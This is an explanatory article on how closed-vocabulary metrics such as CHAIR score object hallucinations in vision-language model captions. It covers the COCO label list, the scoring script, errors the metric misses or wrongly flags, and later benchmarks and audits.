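# Closed-vocabulary error metrics and the model failures they cannot see

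## How free-form text is scored against a fixed list of labels

A closed-vocabulary metric counts only the errors that can be expressed with a fixed list of labels. Researchers use such metrics to grade free-form text written by AI models. A program searches the text for words on the list, compares what it finds with a record of what is true, and counts each mismatch as an error. The method is most common in image description, but evaluators also use it to grade radiology reports and answers to questions, and to detect whether a chatbot refused a request.

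A model is given a photograph of a bareheaded man sitting alone on a park bench and writes the caption "A man in a hat sits on a bench beside a dog." The caption contains two errors, the hat and the dog. CHAIR, a widely used closed-vocabulary metric for image descriptions, counts only the dog as an error because hats aren't on its list of objects. It finds three listed objects in the caption (a person, a bench and a dog), so the error rate is one in three. If the caption mentioned the hat but not the dog, the error rate would be zero.

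The model in this example is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Such models write fluently, but parts of what they write, usually called hallucinations, may have no basis in the image. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly as any inconsistency between a response and either the image or established world knowledge. It sorts conflicts with the image into wrong objects (peaches instead of apples), wrong attributes of a real object (the shape or color of a clock) and wrong scenes or relations (something placed on the left that is actually on the right). CHAIR covers only the first category, and only for some objects.

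To check a description, an evaluator needs reference labels, which are annotations of what is true of the image. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions. A cautious model can have high precision but poor coverage. For example, the caption "A man" contains no mistakes but leaves out the bench. The metric itself can make two kinds of mistake. A missed error is a real error that the metric does not count, like the hat. A false alarm is correct text that it counts as an error, which would happen if a dog did lie beside the bench but nobody had labeled it.

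### Where the 80 objects come from

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It took its images and its list of labels from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs built for research on recognizing and outlining objects (Lin, Maire et al., *Microsoft COCO*, 2014).

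The COCO team gathered 272 candidate categories from an earlier dataset, from frequent words for visible things, and from children aged four to eight who were asked to name every object in sight. Team members voted on the candidates according to how common and useful each was and how much variety it added, and chose 91. They included only "things", objects that an annotator can pick out one at a time, and left out "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. The 2014 release outlines objects in only 80 of the 91 categories. The team dropped hats, shoes and eyeglasses because the photographs contained too many of them, and blenders and hair brushes because they were too rare. It also dropped mirrors, windows, doors and street signs, which were ambiguous and hard to label, and plates and desks, because annotators confused plates with bowls and desks with dining tables.

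These reasons make sense for a team that has to pay people to trace outlines, but they have nothing to do with how often a captioning model hallucinates a hat or a window. Four years later, Rohrbach and colleagues restricted their study to the 80 categories "for easier analysis", so the labeling budget of 2014 determined which hallucinations CHAIR could count.

### From caption to score

The code that Rohrbach and colleagues released works almost entirely by looking up words:

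1. The script puts the caption in lower case, splits it into words and makes each word singular, so that "dogs" becomes "dog".
2. It applies a short set of rules for pairs of words. "Hot dog" stays together and does not count as a dog. "Baby elephant" becomes "elephant", because "baby" alone would count as a person. "Train track" also stays together and then drops out, since it has no entry.
3. It looks up what remains in a synonym list with one line for each of the 80 objects. "Chef", "skier" and "policeman" all lead to *person*, "beagle" and "corgi" to *dog*, "fridge" to *refrigerator*. The script discards every word that appears on no line.
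4. It builds the reference set for the image. This contains every category that COCO's annotators outlined there, plus every listed object that the same word search finds in the captions people wrote for that image (COCO has five for each).
5. It compares the two and marks a mention as hallucinated if its object is not in the reference set.
6. It adds up the mentions and the captions over the whole test.

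The fourth step uses two kinds of annotation because each is incomplete. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, while people writing captions call all of these "table". Including the human captions means a model isn't penalized for correctly mentioning a coffee table. Captions also leave out much of what is in a picture, and the outlines supply objects they omit. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone produced higher hallucination rates, which they judged to be wrong. The outlines are fairly thorough within their 80 categories. Eight workers checked each image, a category moved on to the later stages if even one worker marked it, and Lin and colleagues estimated that this found over 99% of the categories that passed later checks.

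Two scores come out at the end:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The "i" stands for instance and the "s" for sentence. In 2018 a caption was a single sentence, but researchers now apply CHAIRs to whole descriptions, so one wrong object is enough to flag a long paragraph. Here are both scores for three invented captions, starting with the one about the man on the bench.

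| Caption | Reference set | Listed mentions | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a hat sits on a bench beside a dog. | person, bench | person, bench, dog | dog |
| A kitchen with a stove, a fridge and a sink. | oven, refrigerator, sink, bowl | oven, refrigerator, sink | none |
| A skier stands next to a car, and a second skier waits behind the car. | person, skis | person, car, person, car | car, car |

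The captions contain ten mentions of listed objects, three of them hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 3/10, or 30%. Two of the three captions contain at least one of these hallucinations, so CHAIRs is 67%. The hat does not affect the numerator or denominator of either score.

The 30% depends on how mentions are counted and combined across captions, which the formula leaves open. The released code counts every mention and pools the totals, so the repeated "car" counts as two errors. Averaging the three captions' rates instead gives 28%. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, writes CHAIRi with sets of distinct objects, so the second "car" isn't counted. Pooling the captions that way gives 2/8, or 25%.

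Precision is one minus CHAIRi, here 70%. The reference sets hold eight objects in total, and the captions mention all but the bowl and the skis, so coverage is 75%. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, compute both figures this way and combine them into F1, their harmonic mean, which is about 72% for the three captions. They report F1 alongside CHAIR because a model can lower its hallucination rate by describing less.

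### Why researchers adopted it

In 2018 the standard automatic scores for captions were CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, which measure how closely a model's caption resembles captions people wrote for the same image. A caption can score well on them if enough of its words match, even if it names something that isn't in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One model's caption put her on a bench that did not exist, and a second model's caption did not mention a bench. CIDEr scored the caption with the invented bench at 0.87 and the correct one at 0.54. SPICE also gave the wrong caption a higher score, 0.22 to 0.13, and only METEOR scored the correct one slightly higher. CHAIR counted one hallucinated object among three in the first caption and none in the second.

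The same problem appeared when some developers trained models to raise CIDEr directly. For a model named TopDown, this training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Of the five models compared with and without this training, three hallucinated more, one hallucinated about as much and one hallucinated slightly less. CIDEr rose for all five, so it could not show which models had started to hallucinate more.

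CHAIR was also practical. The labels already existed in COCO, and the script needs no human judge or second model. The same captions always produce the same score. Unlike a similarity score such as 0.54, the output shows which word was flagged and where it appears in the caption, so a researcher can check it against the picture.

The 2018 evidence that CHAIR reflects human preferences is positive but limited. Crowd workers rated captions from five models on 500 images, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with their ratings, and combining it with CHAIRs raised this to 0.32. Adding CHAIRs to METEOR and SPICE improved their correlations by similar amounts. A correlation of 0.32 still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The workers also rated each caption overall and did not mark individual errors, so the study can't be used to estimate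 how many hallucinations CHAIR missed.

In the main 2018 test, between 7.4% and 17.7% of each model's captions included a hallucinated object. For nearly every model, the most common hallucinated object was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". These figures are specific to the captions of that period, which averaged about nine words.

### CHAIR in 2026

Researchers still use CHAIR to evaluate models much newer than the ones it was built for. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it with 822 citations. Most of the 2026 papers that report CHAIR scores propose a method for reducing hallucination in vision-language models, and present a lower score as part of the evidence that the method works.

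The setup has become a convention. In August 2026, Jeong and colleagues sampled 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set, asked each model "Please describe this image in detail." and allowed replies of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the official synonym list and the combined reference set, as in 2018. Chen, Qin and colleagues called the 500-image sample "the common setting" in *VIGOR* (November 2026). Five other 2026 papers also used 500 COCO images: *See Only When Needed* (June), *RVSD* and *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (September), and *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November). Researchers seem to adopt the number from earlier papers. *PruneHal* (2025), for instance, took its 500 images from two earlier papers on reducing hallucination.

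Some papers use larger samples. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) uses 1,000 images and *SAVERA* (2026) uses 5,000. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a larger sample. It uses CHAIR to label individual words as hallucinated or not, then tests other detectors against those labels. CHAIR is usually not the only test. According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, the field has no single standard metric, and papers report CHAIR alongside other checks, including POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image.

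Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the setup looks the same. Jeong and colleagues report a CHAIRs of 52.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that many of these papers use as a baseline. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) reports 50.0% for the same model on a different sample of 500 images. Chance could explain that gap, because a rate near 50% measured on 500 captions has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. Comparing two methods on the same images removes some of this noise but not the effect of caption length, and the papers set different limits. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* stops its models at 128 tokens, a quarter of what Jeong and colleagues allow.

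CHAIRs depends heavily on caption length. Wang and Lai also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, and found a hallucinated object in 57.8% of its captions, which makes it look worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B. But a smaller share of the objects it mentions are hallucinated, with a CHAIRi of 9.5% against 14.0%. Its descriptions averaged 402 tokens and the older model's 118, and a longer description has more chances to include a hallucinated object. For the same reason, the rise in CHAIRs from 7.4–17.7% in 2018 to the 50–58% that Wang and Lai report for three of their four models does not show that quality declined.

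That reversal comes from the aggregation, one of four places where the procedure can fail. The other three come earlier. The list determines which errors can count, and the hat given to the bareheaded man isn't on it. The matching compares spelling rather than meaning, so the color orange can be counted as the fruit, as Wang and Lai point out. The people who write the reference labels overlook things, so a model that correctly mentions something they missed is marked wrong.

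## Errors with no label: unlisted objects, attributes and relations

Adding more objects to CHAIR's list would let it catch some of the errors it misses, such as the hat in the caption about the bareheaded man. But if that caption had also called a green bench red, CHAIR would still miss the mistake, because it checks only which objects a caption mentions, not their colors.

### How unlisted objects drop out of the score

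Sort every object mention in a set of captions by whether the object is on the list. Let M_in be the number of mentions of listed objects and H_in the number of those that are wrong. M_out and H_out are the same counts for unlisted objects. To isolate the effect of the list, assume that the metric judges every listed object correctly. Then:

measured rate = H_in ÷ M_in

true rate = (H_in + H_out) ÷ (M_in + M_out)

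If a caption mentions a hat, M_out goes up by one. If the image contains no hat, H_out also goes up by one. The measured rate includes neither count, so the score is the same whether the hat is real, invented or never mentioned.

Suppose a model's captions contain 10 mentions of listed objects, 1 of them wrong, and 10 mentions of unlisted objects, 3 of them wrong. The metric checks only the listed objects, so it gives an error rate of 1/10, or 10%. The true rate is 4/20, or 20%, because the metric misses three of the four errors.

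The size of the gap depends on two things. Write u for the share of all mentions that are off the list, and r_in and r_out for the error rates on listed and unlisted objects. Then:

true rate − measured rate = u × (r_out − r_in)

In the example this is 0.5 × (30% − 10%), or 10 percentage points. The score is accurate if a model rarely mentions unlisted objects, or if it gets them wrong about as often as listed ones. The score can also be too high. If the two error rates were swapped, it would be 30% while the true rate stayed at 20%. COCO's team favored common objects, and models have presumably had more training on dogs than on corkscrews, so r_out is probably the larger error rate.

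CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Under the same assumption, it can be lower than the true share but never higher, because counting unlisted objects could only add captions, such as one whose only hallucinated object is a hat.

Checking the words that CHAIR flags does not reveal H_out. Wang and Lai, for instance, had Claude Opus 5.5 look at the images and judge 318 objects that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated, so their check left out every word that wasn't on the list. Such an audit can find false alarms, but finding missed errors requires reading the whole caption.

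### Tests beyond the 80 objects

One way to measure the effect of the list is to plant errors in captions and see which ones a metric finds. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) did this with two datasets to compare CHAIR with their own metric, ALOHa, which uses a language model to pick out objects and has no fixed list. The older dataset, FOIL, takes captions of COCO images and replaces an object with a similar one, such as "bus" with "car". The replacements come from COCO's own categories, so they are on CHAIR's list. The second dataset, nocaps-FOIL, was built by Petryk and colleagues in a similar way from nocaps, whose captioned photographs include objects outside COCO's categories.

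| Metric | Errors located, FOIL | Errors located, nocaps-FOIL | Detection score, FOIL | Detection score, nocaps-FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.0% | 14.4% | 92.5 | 58.3 |
| ALOHa | 40.0% | 45.2% | 61.4 | 69.5 |

The first two columns give the share of altered captions in which the metric located the planted object. The detection score measures how well the metric distinguished altered captions from intact ones, and a method that always gives the same answer scores 50. The share of errors CHAIR located fell from four in five to one in seven, and its detection score fell most of the way to 50.

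ALOHa did much worse than CHAIR on FOIL. Petryk and colleagues call that dataset a best case for CHAIR, because exact word matching easily finds a swap between two listed objects. ALOHa compares meanings, so it may give partial credit when a car is confused with a bus. ALOHa's advantage is that it works about equally well on both datasets, though it fails to locate more than half of the errors on each. The rules for locating an error also slightly favored CHAIR, which got credit if any word it flagged was wrong, while ALOHa had to give the wrong object its lowest score.

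The list may not explain the whole drop. The nocaps collection sorts its images into three groups by how far their objects stray from COCO's categories, and CHAIR should do much better on the group closest to COCO. It located 13% of the errors there, 18% in the middle group and 12% in the farthest. Something else about the new dataset, perhaps the choice of replacement words or the reference labels, must have hurt CHAIR too. (ALOHa's figures for the three groups, 47% to 49%, all lie above its overall figure of 45%. An average can't do that, so at least one of these numbers is probably off, but the distance from CHAIR's 14% is large either way.)

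Planted errors are also tidier than natural ones, so Petryk and colleagues had experts mark the hallucinated words in 490 captions of COCO images, a collection they named HAT. In the 400-caption test set, CHAIR located an error in 6.7% of the captions that contained one, and ALOHa in 20.3%. CHAIR was built for COCO images, but the experts also marked wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric is designed to detect.

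The OpenCHAIR benchmark, introduced in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023), gives an idea of how many objects CHAIR's list leaves out. It has about 5,000 images, roughly as many as the COCO test set it is compared with, but they show about 2,400 types of object instead of 80. CHAIR's list lacks everyday things such as shoes and guitars, as well as wheelchairs, tigers and wands. In one of the paper's examples, a captioning model mentions scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat. CHAIR checks only the scissors, so the other four mentions fall into M_out.

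The figure of 2,400 shows how much there is to describe beyond the list, but it can't be used to estimate u. Ben-Kish and colleagues asked a language model to write captions about varied objects, preferably ones that COCO doesn't label, and then generated pictures to match. Ordinary photographs contain more of the objects COCO labels, such as people and chairs, and fewer unlabeled ones, such as emeralds.

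### What a set of nouns cannot express

CHAIR's script reduces both "A red cup on a blue table" and "A blue cup under a red table" to a cup and a dining table. If the image shows the first scene, the second caption gets both colors and the cup's position wrong, but CHAIR counts zero errors in two mentions for each caption.

The script computes a caption's score only from the nouns it extracts and the image's reference set, so any two captions that yield the same nouns get the same score on every image. The metric therefore cannot detect an error that leaves the extracted nouns unchanged. Better reference labels don't help, because the script discards adjectives and prepositions before it compares the caption with the labels.

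This rules out a long list of ordinary mistakes:

- **Attributes.** A red car and a blue car are both *car*.
- **Relations.** A man riding a horse and a man standing next to it both give *person* and *horse*. So do a horse chasing a man and a man chasing a horse.
- **Counts.** The script makes every noun singular, so "three dogs" and "a dog" are the same.
- **Actions.** A sleeping dog and a running dog are both *dog*.
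- **Written text.** If a caption misquotes a shop sign, the wrong words usually match nothing on the list.

A counting error can even improve the score. The caption "A man in a hat sits on a bench beside a dog" has one error in three listed mentions, a rate of 33%. If the caption adds "while another man looks on", though nobody else is in the picture, CHAIR counts a second mention of *person* and marks it correct because the image does contain a person. The rate falls to one in four, or 25%, although the caption now contains one more error.

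### Benchmarks that label attributes and relations

Researchers have built benchmarks for these other errors since at least 2023, mostly by asking models direct questions. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,004 images, with labels for the objects in each, their attributes, and which pairs of objects touch. Attributes include an object's state (such as color or shape), how many there are and what it is doing. In the first of the benchmark's two parts, a model describes each image freely, and a program scores the objects mentioned in the same way as CHAIR. In the second, the model answers 14,216 yes-or-no questions: 4,924 about whether an object exists, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations.

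AMBER tests attributes and relations only through yes-or-no questions because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a model describing an image freely may not mention any attributes, which would leave nothing to score. The relation questions cover only whether two objects are in direct contact, so they can't distinguish riding a horse from leaning on it, or left from right.

Some of the questions have a false premise, such as a wrong color or an absent object, so the right answer is "no". For three of the nine models tested, the table gives the share of these questions that each model rejected.

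| False premise | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object that isn't there | 71.5% | 83.5% | 89.6% |
| Wrong state | 43.8% | 75.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong number | 59.1% | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong action | 73.0% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Contact that doesn't exist | 60.2% | 55.4% | 90.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 accepted more than half of the wrong states but less than a third of the absent objects. Qwen-VL did worst on contact. GPT-4V, the strongest model in 2023, rejected every kind of error about equally well, partly because it often answered "no". When it answered "no" to a question about an object's state, it was right only 73% of the time.

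These rates come from models that newer ones have since outperformed, and they don't show how often a model makes such mistakes in its own captions. A question about a purple lemon already contains the error, but a model writing a caption may not mention the lemon's color at all.

Benchmarks devoted to relations cover more than contact. According to *ChainMPQ* (2025), MMRel has about 10,140 yes-or-no questions on spatial relations, actions and comparisons, with real photographs and generated images, some deliberately counterintuitive. R-Bench mainly uses nocaps images, which models are less likely to have seen in training, and tests whether a model infers a relation merely because it often occurs with the objects in view. *Reefknot* (2024) tests perceptual and cognitive relations through three tasks. It found that models can hallucinate relations more severely than objects and are especially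 prone to errors about perceptual relations. The newest of these question sets, *KnowHal* (2026), covers objects, attributes and relations, as well as background knowledge about what an image shows.

Asking a model questions avoids the problem of finding errors in free text. Park, Kim and Kim (2025) addressed that problem in *HalLoc*, a set of 155,953 texts in which each wrong word is labelled as an object, attribute, relationship or scene error (a scene word might be "sunny" or "office"). They had GPT-4 insert wrong details into correct answers, instructions and captions. Workers checked 300 of the texts and found that 91% of the inserted details were actually false.

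Park and colleagues also ran CHAIR on these 39,237 captions, which average 58 words. It found 8% of the words that name a wrong object and could not produce a score for attributes, relationships or scenes. Only 3% of the words it flagged were planted object errors, which suggests that the matching or the reference labels also caused problems on these images, so the 8% can't be blamed on the list alone. A small model that they trained on similar planted errors found 70% of the object errors and between 60% and 71% of the other three types, so automatic detection was possible. However, the same process produced the errors in its training data and in the test, so the model might do worse on natural errors.

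### Most errors are not about objects

Park and colleagues chose how many errors of each type to plant, so their dataset can't show how common each type is. To measure that, people have to check what models actually write. In *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), 211 annotators checked about 6,900 descriptions by twelve models, marking each wrong word or phrase and sorting it into one of six types.

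| Type of error | All twelve models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.6% | 30.1% | 27.3% | 40.4% |
| Attribute | 31.1% | 34.7% | 33.8% | 36.7% |
| Number | 10.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Relation | 9.1% | 8.2% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| Named person or place | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Text in the image | 3.2% | 12.3% | 15.0% | 8.6% |

About 58% of all errors were not about objects. The share was 60% for the larger Qwen model, 70% for GPT-4o and 73% for the smaller Qwen model. Misread text was much more common in these three than in the group as a whole, perhaps because some older models write short captions that rarely quote a sign.

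Even if CHAIR's list contained every object, it could have counted at most 42% of the errors that Wada and colleagues' annotators marked, and the same limit applies to any metric that counts only objects. If CHAIR recognized one object error in four, as in the invented example above, it would count about 10% of all the errors. The real figure depends on the images and the models, and the boundaries between error types are partly a matter of convention. For example, an annotator could call a wrongly described jacket an object error or an attribute error.

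*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. People checked about 104,300 sentences, most of them from captions by ten models, and found errors in 16,800. Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models. About 27% of sentences from ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, contained an error, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's. The remaining errors were subtle and often concerned visual details or the relations between objects, which made them harder to detect.

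The kind of image also matters. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write long descriptions of 1,000 images, 200 from each of five domains, and had annotators correct the descriptions.

| Domain | Descriptions with an error | Errors found | Most common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film stills | 88% | 613 | Spatial relations |
| Posters | 90% | 576 | Spatial relations |
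| Software screens | 68% | 274 | Misread text |
| Charts | 41% | 192 | Misread text |
| Natural scenes | 26% | 69 | Color and type of object |

Confusing one type of object with another was a leading error only in natural scenes, the domain closest to COCO's photographs. That domain accounted for 69 of the 1,724 errors (4%). The benchmark's designers picked images on which they expected mistakes, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. But the results suggest that CHAIR, which uses everyday photographs and a fixed list of objects, tests a strong model in an area where it now makes few mistakes.

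Models also explain object errors best. Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026), in *GAVEL*, showed six models an image with a faulty sentence and asked what was wrong. GPT-5 graded the explanations out of 100, and all six models scored higher on objects than on any other named type of error. GPT-5's own explanations averaged 78 for objects, 68 for locations and 66 for colors. Qwen3-VL-8B's averaged 60 for objects, 46 for quantities and 42 for sizes. GPT-5 may have graded itself generously, but that would not explain why the other models show the same gap.

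### Would a longer list solve the problem?

A longer list does help with objects. AMBER's list has 337, including natural features and buildings, compared with 80 in the COCO list that CHAIR uses. Using AMBER's list, Wang and colleagues found that open models tended to invent people, while GPT-4V tended to invent background objects such as the sky, the sun and clouds. The COCO list includes people but not the sky, the sun or clouds, so CHAIR would have counted the open models' invented people but missed some of GPT-4V's most typical errors, making GPT-4V look better by comparison than it was.

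AMBER's own list is closed too, however. Its program extracts all the nouns from a description and keeps only those that appear somewhere in AMBER's annotations:

objects scored = nouns in the description ∩ AMBER's list

The filter is meant to remove nouns like "picture", "distance" and "side" that don't name objects in the scene, but it also removes the name of any object that isn't among the 337. If corkscrews aren't on the list, an invented corkscrew wouldn't count in AMBER's score, just as the hat doesn't count in CHAIR's. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classes AMBER as a benchmark without an open vocabulary.

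Reporting several such scores doesn't remove the limitation. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* runs three caption tests, using CHAIR, AMBER's images and OPOPE. OPOPE selects objects with known labels and checks whether the caption mentions them. CHAIR, OPOPE and AMBER's caption score all check captions for nouns that someone has labeled in advance.

Adding more objects to the list soon brings diminishing returns. Of the 2,400 object types in OpenCHAIR, 53% appear at most three times and 22% appear only once. Most of the added entries would rarely be used, and a new batch of images would probably contain objects that still weren't on the list. OpenCHAIR has a larger share of rare objects than ordinary photographs do because Ben-Kish and colleagues sought out unusual ones, but a model can name any of them.

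Each new entry also needs reference labels. If a list includes hats but nobody has recorded which images contain one, the metric will count every correct mention of a hat as an error. Labeling 337 objects across 1,004 images requires about 338,000 decisions about whether an object is present, and labeling 2,400 objects across 5,000 images requires 12 million. OpenCHAIR avoids this work by treating the caption used to generate each image as the record of what is in it. As a result, it can count a correctly named object as hallucinated if that caption doesn't mention it.

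No number of extra nouns would cover the 58% of errors that Wada and colleagues found outside the object category. A list that included combinations such as "red cup" would grow quickly. AMBER's 337 objects and 350 attributes make 117,950 possible pairs. The objects also make 113,232 ordered pairs with each other, and every relation, such as "on", "under" or "holding", needs its own set of those pairs. A program using the list would also have to do more than look up words. For example, it would have to work out that "red" describes the cup in "a red cup on a blue table".

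## Synonyms, word senses and incomplete reference labels

CHAIR can misjudge a caption even when every object it mentions is on the list. It can miss a wrong word if the category is too broad, and it can count a correct word as an error if the script maps the word to the wrong category or an annotator overlooked the object.

### Different things under one label

Ben-Kish and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a goose in a photograph a duck. The synonym list puts both words on the line for *bird*, so CHAIR counts the mention as correct. "Man" and "child" both map to *person*, so a caption about a man passes when the picture shows a child. The same happens with any two words on one line, such as "chef" and "policeman". CHAIR counts each of these errors as a correct mention, which lowers the error rate.

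The broad groups match the labels. COCO's annotators outlined birds without recording their species, so making "duck" a separate category would also require new labels.

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked CHAIR's decisions by hand on more than 400 randomly chosen objects and did the same for their own metric, OpenCHAIR, which uses a language model to judge whether two descriptions match. Hallucinations were rare, so a metric that never flagged anything would have been right most of the time. They therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a metric's accuracy on real objects and its accuracy on hallucinated ones. Across captions from four models, CHAIR scored between 77% and 90% and OpenCHAIR between 93% and 95%. They attribute the gap to CHAIR's coarse synonym groups. But they tested each metric on its own images, and OpenCHAIR's are computer-generated, so the synonym groups may not explain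 all of the gap.

### Words that don't name an object

CHAIR matches words one or two at a time, regardless of what the sentence means. The phrases below are based on examples from Wang and Lai and from Chen and colleagues.

| Phrase in a caption | Object that CHAIR wrongly counts |
|---|---|
| an orange cat | orange (the fruit) |
| a woman seated by the window | chair |
| her hair tied back | tie |
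| a vessel sink | boat |
| there is no dog | dog |
| a shirt that says "cat in the house" | cat |
| a great place for people to relax | person |

The version of the script that Wang and Lai ran counts "seated" as *chair*. It reduces verbs as well as nouns to their basic form, so "seated" becomes "seat", which is a synonym of *chair*.

Each of these phrases causes a false alarm if the image doesn't contain the object. If the object is there, CHAIR counts the phrase as a correct mention, even though the caption never says the object is present. For example, "there is no dog" counts as correct for a photograph of a dog.

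*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of "toilet seat", which can also match *chair*. According to Wang and Lai, the official script already handles this by not counting "seat" as a chair if "toilet" appears in the caption. This leaves a small gap, because the script would also miss an invented seat elsewhere in the bathroom.

Adding more synonyms from a dictionary can introduce errors. Wang and Lai built a larger table of related words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so that their system could recognize an object under another name. They then had to remove 180 entries that caused false matches. For example, WordNet's first sense of "bike" is a motorcycle, and the table listed "toaster" and the surname "Smith" as people.

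### Reading the whole caption

THRONE replaces the word search with small language models that read the full text:

1. A vision-language model describes each of 5,000 COCO images.
2. A language model reads the description, without seeing the image, and answers whether it says that a given object is there. It does this for all 80 categories, which makes 400,000 answers.
3. Three models from the FLAN-T5 family, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, each answer three wordings of the question.
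4. THRONE accepts a verdict only if all nine answers agree and leaves the others out of the score. For most of the vision-language models tested, this removed 2% to 4% of the verdicts.
5. It compares the accepted verdicts with COCO's labels and computes precision and coverage.

In one example, a model describes a fruit shop and writes that the display would appeal to "customers" and "shoppers". CHAIR counts these words as a hallucinated person, but THRONE does not, because the description contains no claim that anyone is in the shop.

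Kaul and colleagues compared CHAIR and THRONE with human judgment on 165 descriptions, 15 from each of eleven models. They deliberately chose two thirds of these from cases where the two methods disagreed. In descriptions where the methods agreed, 2.5% of their judgments were wrong. In the rest, CHAIR was wrong 23.3% of the time and THRONE 8.0%. The methods agreed on about 70% of all descriptions, and after weighting for this, they estimated a precision of 96% for THRONE and 91% for CHAIR. This may slightly overstate CHAIR's precision, because the weights count descriptions, and those that caused disagreement contained more judgments. Weighting by judgments instead raises CHAIR's error rate from about 9% to about 11% and leaves THRONE's at about 4%.

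The largest group of THRONE's errors came from differences in how people use words. COCO's *tv* category includes computer monitors, but a language model given text about a monitor marks TV as absent. CHAIR has a synonym list designed to handle such mismatches. Kaul and colleagues chose not to write special rules for them for THRONE.

THRONE's list of objects is still closed, so if a model invents a hat, the score does not change. THRONE also keeps COCO's broad categories, so a duck reported in place of a goose would still count as a bird.

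### An audit of 440 flagged objects

In November 2026, Wang and Lai published an audit of CHAIR's results for a recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model described 500 COCO images, and CHAIR flagged 440 objects as hallucinated, counting each object once per image.

Wang and Lai first rechecked each caption with a set of rules that accept a word only if it is a noun, skip objects the caption says are absent, and don't treat the color orange as a fruit. The rules removed 127 of the 440. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the rules by reading 232 sentences from which they had removed an object, drawn from several runs of two models. It disagreed with only four removals, all from one image whose caption mentioned "orange fruit".

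That left 313 objects. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the images without seeing COCO's labels and judged each object twice, the second time in reverse order. The table combines the two stages.

| What CHAIR had flagged | Number | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| The color orange | 80 | 18% |
| Words that aren't nouns, such as "seated" and "tied" | 44 | 10% |
| Objects described as absent, and one other case | 3 | 1% |
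| Other words used in a different sense | 114 | 26% |
| Objects that are in the image | 33 | 8% |
| Objects on the boundary of a category | 41 | 9% |
| Unclear cases and other disagreements | 26 | 6% |
| Objects judged absent in one pass only | 41 | 9% |
| Objects judged absent in both passes | 58 | 13% |

CHAIR misread the text in 241 cases (55%), and Wang and Lai attribute another 74 (17%) to the reference labels. Both passes confirmed only 58 of the flagged objects as hallucinations, and at least one pass confirmed 99. CHAIR found a hallucinated object in 57.8% of the captions, but both passes confirmed one in only 54 of the 500 images (10.8%).

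The judge was a model, and Wang and Lai report no human check of its verdicts. Its two passes gave the same answer for 82% of the objects. The kappa between passes, which corrects agreement for chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. Wang and Lai also mixed in 35 objects that COCO's labels list as present, and the judge called none of them absent in both passes. A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged 60 of the objects again and agreed with the first judge about whether the object was absent for 54 of them.

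These checks could miss errors, because two passes by one model are likely to share the same mistakes, and Claude Sonnet, a related model, may share them too. The 35 controls could show whether the judge overlooks real objects, but no controls tested whether it accepts objects that aren't there. If Claude Opus 5.5 made that mistake, 58 is too low. The count of 241 misread words depends much less on how accurately the judge reads the image, because in most of these cases the sentence alone shows that "orange" is a color or that "seated" is not a chair. Even if every other flagged object were a real hallucination, more than half of CHAIR's count would be false alarms.

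### Why newer models trigger more false alarms

Wang and Lai applied the same rules to captions that three other models wrote for the same 500 images. The last column shows the number of false alarms divided by the total length of the captions.

| Model | Words per caption | Objects flagged | False alarms removed by the rules | False alarms per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92 | 431 | 9 (2%) | 0.2 |
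| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 156 | 214 | 51 (24%) | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 318 | 440 | 127 (29%) | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 332 | 491 | 140 (29%) | 0.8 |

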